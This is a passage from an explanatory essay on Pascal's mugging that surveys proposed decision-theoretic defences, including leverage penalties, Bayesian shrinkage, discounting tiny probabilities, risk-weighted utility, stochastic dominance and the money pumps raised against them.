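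An AI would normally resist such a change, because an agent with different goals would probably make fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues think the change would make sense only if the AI expected it to help achieve its original goals, usually because others would treat the AI differently. Those others would need to see at least part of the change. For example, an AI that had visibly come to hate giving in to blackmail might receive fewer threats and lose fewer paperclips as a result.

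The paper doesn't calculate whether this would be worthwhile when the stakes are astronomical. Before making the change, the AI would have to weigh the threats it would deter against the remote chance that someone would carry one out anyway. The same comparison made a policy of refusal uncertain. The conjecture is even harder to apply to offers, because Bostrom's Pascal values the mugger's deal at 99 utils more than his wallet. By his present values, he would lose by becoming someone who turns it down.

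## Lowering the probability as the promise grows, 2007 to 2022

An agent can refuse the mugger and still maximise expected utility, without changing its values, if it has good reason to trust large promises less than small ones. For this to work, its credence in the promise must fall fast enough as the promised payoff grows.

### How fast credence must fall

Let p(V) be the agent's credence that someone who promises V utils will deliver them. The promise is worth V × p(V), so the result depends on how p(V) compares with 1/V. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three cases. For an agent whose wallet is worth 1 util, they might look like this:

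| Credence in a promise of V utils | Worth of a promise of 100 utils | Of 1 million | Of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1,000 × √V) | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/(1,000 × V) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1/(1,000 × V²) | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

If credence falls more slowly than 1/V, a large enough promise always makes paying worthwhile, and here any promise above a million utils is large enough. If credence falls as 1/V, every promise has the same expected value, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the number. The agent should then keep the wallet only if it is worth more than that fixed value. With a credence of 5/V, every large promise would be worth 5 utils, which is more than the wallet is worth, so the agent should pay. If credence falls faster than 1/V, larger promises are eventually worth less than smaller ones.

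If an agent's credence in a promise falls as 1/V, a mugger could do better by making many small promises than one large one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, imagines an agent with a credence of exactly 1/N in a promise to save N lives for $5. Paying would save one life on average. The agent then haggles, offering a penny for N/500 lives. Its credence rises to 500/N, so the penny would also save one life on average. This example shows that the problem arises at 1/V, although *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* treats it as a problem only for credences that fall faster. The agent could avoid it by asking how likely the mugger is to keep all the promises made so far, instead of judging each one separately.

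Capping the expected value of each offer doesn't guarantee a finite total. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal gives a credence of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) to a promise of x happy days, so no promise has an expected value above a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ, which gives the encounter an expected value of about two billionths of a day. The mugger then says that his Boss has arranged for 2ˣ other muggers to silently promise the same x days. The number of muggers doubles each time the probability halves, so each large x now contributes almost a millionth of a day, and the sum over all x is infinite. Pascal gives this story a credence of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but multiplying an infinite sum by that credence still gives an infinite expected value.

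The same thing can happen without a Boss. Suppose that for every positive whole number V, an action has a probability of c/V² of producing V utils, where c is a tiny constant. Each possible payoff adds c/V to the action's expected utility. Larger payoffs add less, but the sum still grows without limit.

Pascal escapes the Boss by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula, and the mugger fairly complains that he is inventing a new function just to avoid paying. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, argues that a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from a wish for sensible-sounding decisions. Anyone using this defence therefore needs an independent reason for credence to fall so quickly.

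### Is a bigger promise harder to believe?

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on Numbers*, replied to Bostrom by comparing the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In Baumann's slightly disguised version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is more than 1. Bostrom's Pascal goes first in this game when he states his odds before hearing the offer. Baumann proposes letting Pascal's credence depend on the amount promised instead.

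That works for money but less well for magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that magic could provide any number of days. Pascal's credence in a promise is his credence that the mugger has magic, multiplied by his credence that a mugger with magic would keep that promise. In Bostrom's story these are 10⁻¹⁵ and one in ten. If the size of the promise doesn't affect the first credence, only the second can fall as the promise grows. It would have to be below one in 1,000 for a promise of 10¹⁸ days, and below one in a quadrillion for 10³⁰ days. It is hard to see why a magician who can provide either with equal ease would be a trillion times less likely to honour the larger promise.

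The size of the promised payoff isn't much of a sign of fraud either, because a swindler and an honest magician who wanted the wallet would both choose a number just large enough to make the deal worth taking at Pascal's odds.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability for a reason unrelated to honesty. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes his comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, in which he proposed that a random person's claims about their own powers should be only weak evidence about whether many people will actually come to harm, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many others.

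A simple count turns this into a rule. Suppose there are N people and at most one person controls each person's fate. Then at most N/V people can each control the fates of V others, so a person picked at random has at most a 1/V chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky, who calls this a leverage penalty, allows for shared responsibility and for several decisive moments in a life, which raises the limit to 100/V but keeps it inversely proportional to V.

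One worry is that this makes people too modest about ordinary problems. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calculates that humanity should begin by giving itself a chance of one in hundreds of billions, or even trillions, of being able to do anything about global warming, because so many future people would be affected. But evidence can overcome such a low starting probability. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the 100 billion people who have lived on Earth decide whether it does. The prior probability of being one of them is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, and looking around the room provides far more.

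The penalty causes trouble when the numbers are much larger. Yudkowsky's mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. When the agent refuses, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky, and people in the next street scream at the sight. The agent still doesn't believe the offer, because believing it would take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, a person's eyes supply only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century. Under the penalty, even a random misfiring of all the agent's neurons is a more likely explanation than the mugger's honesty.

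Later, a colleague shows the agent some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and people alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves. The agent must therefore reject the equations, however well they fit. This objection is more serious than the portal, since the agent rejects good physics because of what it would imply about the agent's importance.

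Yudkowsky found a partial answer. Suppose the portal is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the agent's credence from 1/N to 10⁹/N. That is still negligible, but multiplied by N lives it gives an expected billion lives, so the agent should pay. The amount it will pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that hands over $5 while practically certain that it will do no good.

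If Yudkowsky saw the portal, he would question the calculation that gave the mugger's offer such a tiny probability. The mugger replies that if seeing a portal would change Yudkowsky's mind, he must already give the offer a higher credence than he admits. Yudkowsky rejects this because he thinks only real evidence should make him rethink his starting point. He concedes that this position is logically incoherent, but thinks it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power.

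The leverage penalty alone does not make the agent's total expected utility finite. If there is a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. He offered this only as his best current idea and expected readers to find faults in it.

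Hanson's count leaves several gaps. It assumes a finite population, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that in an infinite universe everybody could affect V people. A contributor to *tactics against antipascal mugging*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that because the count is of people, it doesn't cover a threat to make one person suffer with enormous intensity. It also doesn't directly cover Bostrom's offer, which concerns Pascal's own future. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes instead of people. This might cover extra days of life, but it isn't obvious that it would cover more intense suffering.

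Kaas raises the more general difficulty that Hanson's reasoning is plausible but not certain, and an agent that treats its doubt as an ordinary probability is still vulnerable to the mugger. If the agent gives a 1 per cent credence to the view that no leverage penalty applies, the mugger's offer keeps at least 1 per cent of the value it had without the penalty. When the offer is 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, that reduction is too small to change the agent's decision.

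### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, approached the problem through ordinary statistics. His *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) starts with online reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. That formula would rate the restaurant with three reviews 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews 4.70.

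Karnofsky applies the same idea to any estimate of how much good an action would do. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution based on what it knew before hearing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. For a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of s shrinks to X/(1 + s²).

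Karnofsky assumes that a mugger's claim is so rough that its error is as large as the claim itself. Then s equals X, and the claim is worth X/(X² + 1), which is slightly less than 1/X. A threat to harm 100 people should therefore count for less than a threat to harm one. Much depends on the assumption about the error:

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 | Adjusted value if the error equals the claim |
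|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 9,901 | 0.000001 |

If the error is fixed, the mugger can make up for the shrinking by naming a bigger number. Wilder claims plausibly have larger errors, but this isn't enough without the bell-shaped prior. Kaas explains that an estimate whose error equals its size is only about 1.65 times likelier if the claim is true than if the real value is zero. The claim is barely evidence, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. A bell curve has such thin tails that a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as probable as one at the centre.

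GiveWell adds that the analysis also works with log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. These have thicker tails, so the mugger's offer can again look worth accepting. Suppose that actions are typically worth about 1 util, give or take a factor of 2.7, and that the mugger's claim could easily be out by a factor of 20. A claim of V then has an adjusted value of about 1.6 × V^0.1. Bostrom's 1,000 quadrillion days shrink to 99 utils, still far more than the wallet is worth. With a larger fixed error, the adjusted value would grow more slowly as V increased, but it would still grow. Toby Ord commented under the post that the right distribution for the mugger's case isn't log-normal either.

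In a later remark that Kaas quotes, Karnofsky said that the crucial question is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and that the shape of the curve isn't essential. This is the 1/V condition again. He thought that any prior failing this test would have "major strange and problematic implications". That may be true, but it defends the prior by appealing to its consequences. He also gives independent support from experience, since people know roughly how much their past actions have achieved, and extravagant claims have usually come to little.

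Kaas doubts that experience can justify such thin tails. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere may expect the first swan in the south to be white, but shouldn't put the chance of another colour at one in a million. Thin tails would also have all but ruled out things that have happened. Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. Under a bell curve, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the median is only one in hundreds of billions.

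Kaas was mainly defending charities that try to prevent human extinction, and one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, funded the essay. But the essay also describes a prior that would suit a defender of the 1/V condition, in which a charity's chance of saving at least X lives per million dollars is (10/X)^1.5. The chance is one in 1,000 for 1,000 lives and one in a million for 100,000 lives, which good evidence could overcome. For 10¹⁸ lives it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, low enough to dismiss a mugger who has no evidence. This prior avoids the worst effects of a bell curve, but data on real charities can't show that the same formula holds for payoffs trillions of times larger than any observed.

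Kaas suggests a test for people who think their prior in some claim is astronomically low. They imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is fair otherwise. Anyone who would be persuaded by 40 heads in a row must already give the claim a probability of around one in a trillion or more. Yudkowsky's refusal to learn from imaginary evidence would block this test, but it would lead to the same incoherence.

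### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can keep his wallet without deciding how fast his credence falls as the promised reward grows. In their "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to the Wager, they pair each remote reward for paying with an equally large and equally likely reward for refusing. In the dialogue, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of life because he refused.

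Some small probabilities still count under this rule. Pascal accepts that a car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse, and that this chance counts against frivolous drives because the journey is less likely to make the climate better. He also steps away from the mugger, who might knock him out. The chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, but moving away lowers all of these chances with no offsetting increase.

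The reply therefore depends on having no evidence that favours either side. Yudkowsky argues that even if the prior probabilities balanced exactly, the mugger's words would upset the balance, because he is unlikely to say "I will save them" exactly as often when he will save them as when he will do the opposite. In Bostrom's version, if paying made the reward just 1 per cent likelier, that increase would be worth as much as the wallet.

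Hiller and Hasan point out that a real magician would hardly need a wallet. This lowers Pascal's credence in the mugger's powers, but Pascal needs to know whether he is more likely to be rewarded for paying or for refusing. A mugger who does have the powers has at least said that he will reward payment, so paying is still slightly more likely to be rewarded unless some other benefactor is just as likely to reward a refusal. The stranger in the dialogue says that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, but not knowing which probability is larger is different from knowing that they are equal.

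Pairing also works less well when there are infinitely many possibilities. If the rewards for paying and for refusing each have infinite total expected utility, the difference between them is ∞ − ∞. Whether the rewards cancel completely or leave a remainder then depends on how they are matched, a problem that also arose with the cards in the Pasadena game. Hiller and Hasan's reply works best against a single finite offer from a person who gives no evidence.

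### Mistakes about tiny probabilities

Karnofsky's adjustment shrinks an estimate of value, and in Russell's dialogue Arnauld asks Pascal to do something similar with his estimate of the probability that a mugger is honest. Pascal objects that if he can't tell the better muggers from the worse ones at all, he should ignore his impressions and use the average for every mugger. Arnauld agrees that this would work in such a simple case. But real impressions carry some information, so Pascal should adjust his credence somewhat, and he may misjudge by how much.

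Arnauld therefore describes a more realistic model that uses powers of ten. The true probabilities centre on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, so about 95 per cent of them lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². Pascal's guesses are too high as often as too low, and his errors have a standard deviation of three powers of ten. Such errors don't cancel in an expected-utility calculation. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value.

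In the model, when Pascal guesses a probability of 10⁻¹², the true exponent has a mean of about −14.8 and a variance of about 2.8. The average probability is 2.6 × 10⁻¹², because a few muggers with much better chances dominate the average. Pascal should therefore raise his estimate and accept an offer that seems to return 100 times the value of his wallet. Arnauld says that Pascal should divide his estimate by 225 and refuse, but that figure comes out only if one uses the reciprocal of a variance in place of the variance itself.

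Higher guesses should fall, by a factor of about nine for a guess of 10⁻¹⁰. A guess of 10⁻²⁰ should rise by a factor of about 900,000, compared with about 1,500 in Arnauld's calculation. In both calculations, as with Arnauld's two kinds of mugger, the correction favours those who seem least honest. It is also finite, so a large enough promise still outweighs the low probability.

Arnauld concludes that allowing for errors doesn't solve the theoretical problem but may help with a practical one. He imagines future donors choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project to build "magical machines" that might benefit far more people. Nobody is raising the payoff to beat the donors' estimate, so a finite correction could change their decision. Making that correction would require knowing how large their errors tend to be and how often such projects succeed, but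 an untried long shot has no record to learn from.

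## Giving tiny probabilities little or no weight, 2013 to 2026

A large enough promised payoff can outweigh any finite correction to the agent's estimates. Some philosophers have therefore proposed changing the decision rule itself, so that the agent gives tiny probabilities less weight than expected utility theory does, or none.

Nicholas Smith revived Nicolaus Bernoulli's version of this idea in 2014. Under his principle of rationally negligible probabilities, every gamble has some probability threshold above zero, and an agent may ignore outcomes less likely than that threshold without being irrational. Smith's reason is that no practical task requires infinite precision. The principle gives the Pasadena game a definite value. For example, an agent who ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000 has only nine payoffs left, and their contributions to the expected value add up to about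 0.75 in any order.

Smith's agent isn't necessarily safe from muggers, though. The threshold for ignoring a probability can differ between gambles, and Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of any of them. The agent could therefore ignore the least likely outcomes of the Pasadena game and still hand Bostrom's mugger the wallet.

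Monton takes a stricter view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because maximising expected utility can needlessly give people a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door".

Kosonen tells a story in which this happens to a whole planet. Every fifty years for a billion years, Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer fifty years of agony. The chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility accepts all 20 million offers, and the planet almost certainly suffers for a billion years. The policy of refusing is almost certain to do better in the long run, even though people often defend expected utility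 by appealing to long-run results.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring such chances. Evidence is usually too imprecise to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, so rounding that probability down to zero is sometimes justified. This would explain why someone might ignore a mugger but not a lottery with known odds. But if the evidence can't distinguish 10⁻¹² from 10⁻²⁰, it doesn't obviously favour zero over either.

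### Which outcomes are too unlikely to count?

A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, each far less likely than any sensible threshold for ignoring outcomes. If a bet pays $10 when the top card is red, an agent who applies the threshold to each order will ignore them all. The natural fix is to group the orders by payoff, since $10 and nothing each have a probability of ½.

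Grouping doesn't help if the payoffs vary. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but every possible payoff is too unlikely to count.

Small differences between payoffs can even turn a good bet into a bad one. Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million and calculates as if one of the remaining outcomes were certain. A coin toss that wins $1 million or loses $10 is worth about $500,000 to this agent. Now suppose the prize is instead one of a million equally likely amounts, from $1,000,000.00 up to $1,009,999.99. Each amount has a probability of one in 2 million, so the agent ignores them all and treats the $10 loss as certain. The agent now refuses the bet, even though it is slightly better than before.

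An agent could instead ignore the least likely outcomes until their combined probability reaches one in a million. It would then ignore only two of the million amounts and accept the bet. But a mugger's jackpot with a probability of 0.9 in a million would be more likely than any one of those amounts, so the agent would ignore two of them and count the jackpot.

Ignoring unlikely outcomes also conflicts with dominance. A free ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize can only help, but an agent that ignores that chance has no reason to take it. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that Smith's proposal must either violate dominance or allow people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Small risks can build up, as they did under Buffon's rule. If an agent ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, it will accept a penny for a 1-in-20,000 risk of death. If the offer is repeated 100,000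 times, the agent stands to gain $1,000 but has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

Smith and Monton reply that an agent should judge choices together when they are similar enough. This resolves the pennies case, but the agent then needs to know which choices to judge together.

### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a cleaner version, which others call tail discounting. The agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small fixed amount of probability at each end, and calculates the expected utility of the rest. If two gambles tie, the agent looks at the parts it cut off and prefers a gamble that stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

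This deals with the cards and with Pruss's game, because cutting a little off each end of the range of outcomes keeps nearly all of them, no matter how finely they are divided. Like Buffon's threshold, it also gives the St. Petersburg game a modest price. The tiebreaker lets the agent take the free lottery ticket.

The difficulty is that, close to the cut-off, no increase in payoff can make up for the slightest drop in probability, a point Kosonen credits to Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose the agent cuts off one in a million at each end. A one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone alive then counts for nothing, while a 1.000001-in-a-million chance of a dollar counts for a little. The agent must choose the dollar, however many lives are at stake.

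A mugger could exploit this threshold. He gains nothing by promising more while the agent's credence in his promise is just below it. But if he can raise that credence to just above the threshold, perhaps by dressing better, he can promise a payoff large enough that the agent will hand over everything it owns.

Kosonen describes a scheme of this kind against a simpler agent, which ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and gives the others full weight. The agent owns a ticket with a 0.0999999 per cent chance of winning $1 million, which it considers worthless. A dealer offers to raise the chance to exactly 0.1 per cent for $500. The agent pays, because it values the new ticket at $1,000. By ordinary expected value, the extra one-in-a-billion chance of $1 million is worth a tenth of a cent.

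A discounter could answer that the threshold is vague. Monton discusses another remedy, reducing the weight of probabilities just above the threshold. The agent would then pay less for the ticket, but a bigger prize could offset this. Kosonen doesn't find this scheme especially worrying, since the agent gets something for its money, and an agent with unbounded utility also accepts deals that are almost certain to lose.

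Tail discounting protects only against changes at the ends of the distribution. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026) points out in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that real choices more often shift a probability in the middle. For example, Pascal might already have an even chance of winning 10²⁰ happy days, and a mugger might offer to raise that chance by one in 10 quadrillion, which is worth 10,000 days on average. Neither outcome is improbable enough to discount, so under tail discounting Pascal should still give up his wallet.

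To resist this offer as well, an agent would have to ignore small differences in probability wherever they occur. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that such an agent's preferences will run in a circle, assuming only that a better certain outcome is preferable to a worse one and that every outcome could be better or worse. For example, the agent might hold a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results. The dealer offers to add 1 util to every result but take 1,000 utils away from result 1. The agent gains in 999 cases and ignores the one in which it loses, so it accepts. The dealer then makes the same offer with result 2, and so on. After 1,000 trades, every result has gained 1,000 utils and lost 1,000, so the agent has its original lottery back. If the dealer charges a tenth of a util per trade, the agent has lost 100 utils.

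### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Another way to give unlikely prizes less weight is to change how the agent weighs all probabilities, without a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, and the philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in 2013 to accommodate it. An agent in her theory has a utility function and also a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If a gamble gives a probability p of a prize y and nothing otherwise, and nothing has a utility of 0, the gamble is worth

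r(p) × u(y)

An expected-utility maximiser has r(p) = p. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of 100 utils is worth 25 utils instead of 50.

This cautious agent would turn down Bostrom's mugger. A credence of 10⁻¹⁶ gets a weight of 10⁻³², so a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth only 10⁻¹⁴ utils. But the mugger can raise his offer to 10³³ days, which is worth 10 utils, enough for the agent to hand over the wallet. As long as r(p) is above zero and utility has no ceiling, some promise will be large enough, and the mugger can make a large promise as easily as a small one.

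In Buchak's theory, the caution that helps an agent resist a mugger's promises also makes it easier to threaten. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement over it, weighted by a function r of the improvement's probability. If refusing a mugger carries a probability p of losing L utils, refusal is worth −L + r(1 − p) × L. With r(p) = p², this is almost exactly −2pL for tiny p, twice the loss an expected-utility maximiser would count.

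The agent could set r(p) to exactly zero for very small p, and Buchak took seriously the idea of ignoring such probabilities. This would stop the promises from swaying the agent, but it would bring back the threshold and its problems.

### Paying to avoid a later choice

The most serious exploit against discounters relies on their breaking von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule of independence. Under this rule, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse a preference between them. Discounting breaks the rule because a gamble's probabilities shrink when it becomes part of a larger lottery, and one of them can fall below the threshold.

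Kosonen turns this into a money pump. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000. It owns a ticket with a 1-in-50 chance of winning $10,000. If the ticket wins, a dealer will offer to swap the $10,000 for a 1-in-50 chance of $1 million. Before the draw, the dealer offers to cancel this later swap for a $100 fee.

| What the agent could do | Result | Expected dollars | Value to the discounter |
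|---|---|---|---|
| Pay no fee and refuse the swap | 1/50 chance of $10,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Pay no fee and accept the swap | 1/2,500 chance of $1 million | $400 | 0 |
| Pay the fee to cancel the swap | 1/50 chance of $10,000, minus $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent foresees that if the ticket wins, it will accept the swap, because a 1-in-50 chance of $1 million will then be worth $20,000 to it. Before the draw, however, the plan to swap offers only a 1-in-2,500 chance of $1 million, which the agent ignores, so it pays $100 to stop itself from swapping. It could have had the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, so it ends up $100 worse off whether or not the ticket wins. An expected-utility maximiser would not pay, because it would be glad to swap.

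Lowering the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the agent ignores only probabilities below one in a quadrillion, and its ticket pays $10,000 if a coin lands heads. The later swap would give it a 1.5-in-a-quadrillion chance of 10²⁰ dollars, worth $150,000. Before the toss, the chance is only half that, which is below the threshold, so the agent would pay almost $5,000 to cancel the swap.

Kosonen considers how a discounter might escape. It could choose whatever looks best at the moment, without anticipating later offers. It would then keep its ticket and pay no fee, but the dealer can run the scheme in reverse. The agent starts with the 1-in-2,500 chance of $1 million, which it considers worthless, and pays $100 to exchange it for a 1-in-50 chance of $10,000. If that chance comes up, it swaps the $10,000 for a 1-in-50 chance of $1 million. It has then paid $100 to get back its original prospects.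 Anticipating later offers would have prevented this loss, although it caused the earlier one.

A more promising reply is that the agent can plan to keep the $10,000 if it wins, and stick to that plan even though it will then prefer the swap. The agent loses little by doing so here, but Kosonen describes a version in which sticking to the plan is terrible.

Suppose the agent has a 99.8 per cent chance of receiving a dollar. Otherwise, it must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of horrible torture and a 51 per cent chance of a dollar. The agent makes a plan before it knows whether it will face this choice. If it plans to gamble, its overall risk of torture is 0.098 per cent, just below its threshold, so it ignores the risk and treats the dollar as certain. If it plans to take nothing, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of missing out on the dollar, which is large enough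 to count. It therefore plans to gamble. If the choice does come up, a resolute agent must accept a 49 per cent chance of torture for the sake of a dollar. Kosonen argues that no reasonable theory recommends this. Even a discounter that wouldn't stick to the plan would want to commit itself to the gamble beforehand if it could.

Other replies add a rule against certain plans, such as paying for something the agent could keep for free. This stops the original scheme, because the agent already owns the ticket. But suppose the agent has to buy the ticket, and the dealer sells it for $50 with the later swap on offer or for $100 without it. The agent knows it would accept the swap, so it pays $100, even though it could have paid $50 and refused the swap. A broader rule would forbid paying more for anything than necessary. The dealer can get around this by slightly changing the odds on the ticket,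 so that the agent is no longer buying exactly the same thing.

A discounter can still object that it never had the option of keeping the ticket for free, because its preferences meant it was always going to swap. Kosonen answers that the argument is meant to test those preferences. *Probability discounting and money pumps*, the version Kosonen published in 2024, still concludes that discounters can be exploited.

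Discounting thus stops a mugger who relies on a tiny probability, but makes the agent vulnerable to a dealer who can split one gamble into two stages. The discounter can lose money when a dealer makes two offers involving a ticket with two possible outcomes, whereas Lin's losses required a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a much less demanding rule, under which the agent may choose any option that no other available option stochastically dominates. Neither keeping the wallet nor trading it for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a fortune stochastically dominates the other, so the agent may refuse the mugger.

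The rule looks far too weak, because it seems to let the agent refuse every favourable bet that carries some risk. Suppose a bet gains the agent 3 utils if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. Taking the bet doesn't stochastically dominate declining it, because declining has a better chance of avoiding a loss.

Tarsney answers that the agent cares about more than the result of the bet. If it wants to maximise the total value in the world, that total also depends on things it can't affect, such as how well past people lived or whether there are happy aliens. The agent is very unsure about these things, and Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. Adding it to each option can make a favourable bet stochastically dominant.

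For example, suppose the background total is as likely to be above zero as below it, and each further unit away from zero is about 10 per cent less likely than the last. The agent can do nothing, take the coin toss, or pay 1 util for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion utils. The chances of reaching various totals are:

| Total utils | Do nothing | Coin toss | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least −20 | 93.2% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
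| At least 0 | 50.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| At least 20 | 6.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| At least 100 billion | practically 0 | practically 0 | one in a billion |

For every total, the coin toss now gives a better chance of reaching it than doing nothing does, so the agent must take the toss. The long shot has a much higher expected gain, 999 utils against 1 for the coin toss, but it lowers the chance of reaching each ordinary total, so the agent may accept or refuse it.

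Tarsney proves that this pattern is general. If the background uncertainty is large enough and has thick enough tails, any option with a higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant. But for any given amount of background uncertainty, an option doesn't become dominant if its advantage depends on a small enough probability of an extreme payoff. If the background followed a bell curve, even the coin toss would never become dominant, however wide the curve, because the chance of an extremely bad total falls so steeply that losing 1 util would matter more than winning 3 at some point along it.

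The size of the background uncertainty therefore determines which long shots are optional. Tarsney's 2026 book gives a rough formula for choosing between a sure benefit and a small chance of an astronomically larger one. The agent must take the long shot if its probability exceeds the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background, measured as the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. Tarsney puts this spread at billions of human lives or more, even if animals don't count. If it were a billion lives, the agent would have to choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a whole future civilisation over saving one life for certain, but would not have to choose a one-in-a-trillion chance.

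The same formula applies to Bostrom's mugger if Pascal values the total happiness in the world. His wallet is worth one happy day, or about one 30,000th of a life. With a background spread of a billion lives, he must accept only if the chance of payment is above about one in 30 trillion. He puts that chance at one in 10 quadrillion, so he may keep his wallet. The mugger can't change this by promising more days, because the size of the prize no longer affects the threshold.

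But if the spread is a trillion lives, the threshold falls to about one in 30 quadrillion, and Pascal must pay. Including animals could easily make the spread that large. Oddly, Pascal would then have to hand over his wallet because he had become less sure how many fish have ever lived, or how happy they were. Someone who cares only about their own life has much less background uncertainty, so they can refuse many more long shots.

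Tarsney accepts that people must sometimes act on small probabilities. He thinks donors will probably have to favour some efforts to prevent human extinction over saving a few lives for certain. But someone who maximises expected value might also have to wear protective equipment to work every day, in case they are carrying an unknown disease that could wipe out humanity. Stochastic dominance probably does not require this, because the benefit is too unlikely relative to the inconvenience.

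An agent with so much freedom could still lose money through its own choices. Suppose it has no preference between prizes A and B. It might turn down A to get B, and later exchange B for A minus a dollar. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but the agent ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken A. In the 2026 book, Tarsney therefore also applies stochastic dominance to plans. An agent that has turned down A must intend to refuse A minus a dollar later. An agent in Lin's position would have to leave open the possibility of keeping some of the first ticket's prizes, rather than plan to trade the ticket away whatever it won. Tarsney conjectures that these requirements prevent every money pump that relies on missing preferences, but has no proof.

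## Reckless, timid or inconsistent: the theorems of 2013 to 2024

Discounting stops the mugger, but only by letting a tiny drop in probability outweigh any increase in the prize. Beckstead and Thomas, in work that grew out of Beckstead's 2013 thesis, show that anyone who avoids this implication must accept another that is just as hard to believe.

Their example takes place on a deathbed. There is no afterlife, but God gives the dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and he keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

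| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1/2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | just under 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

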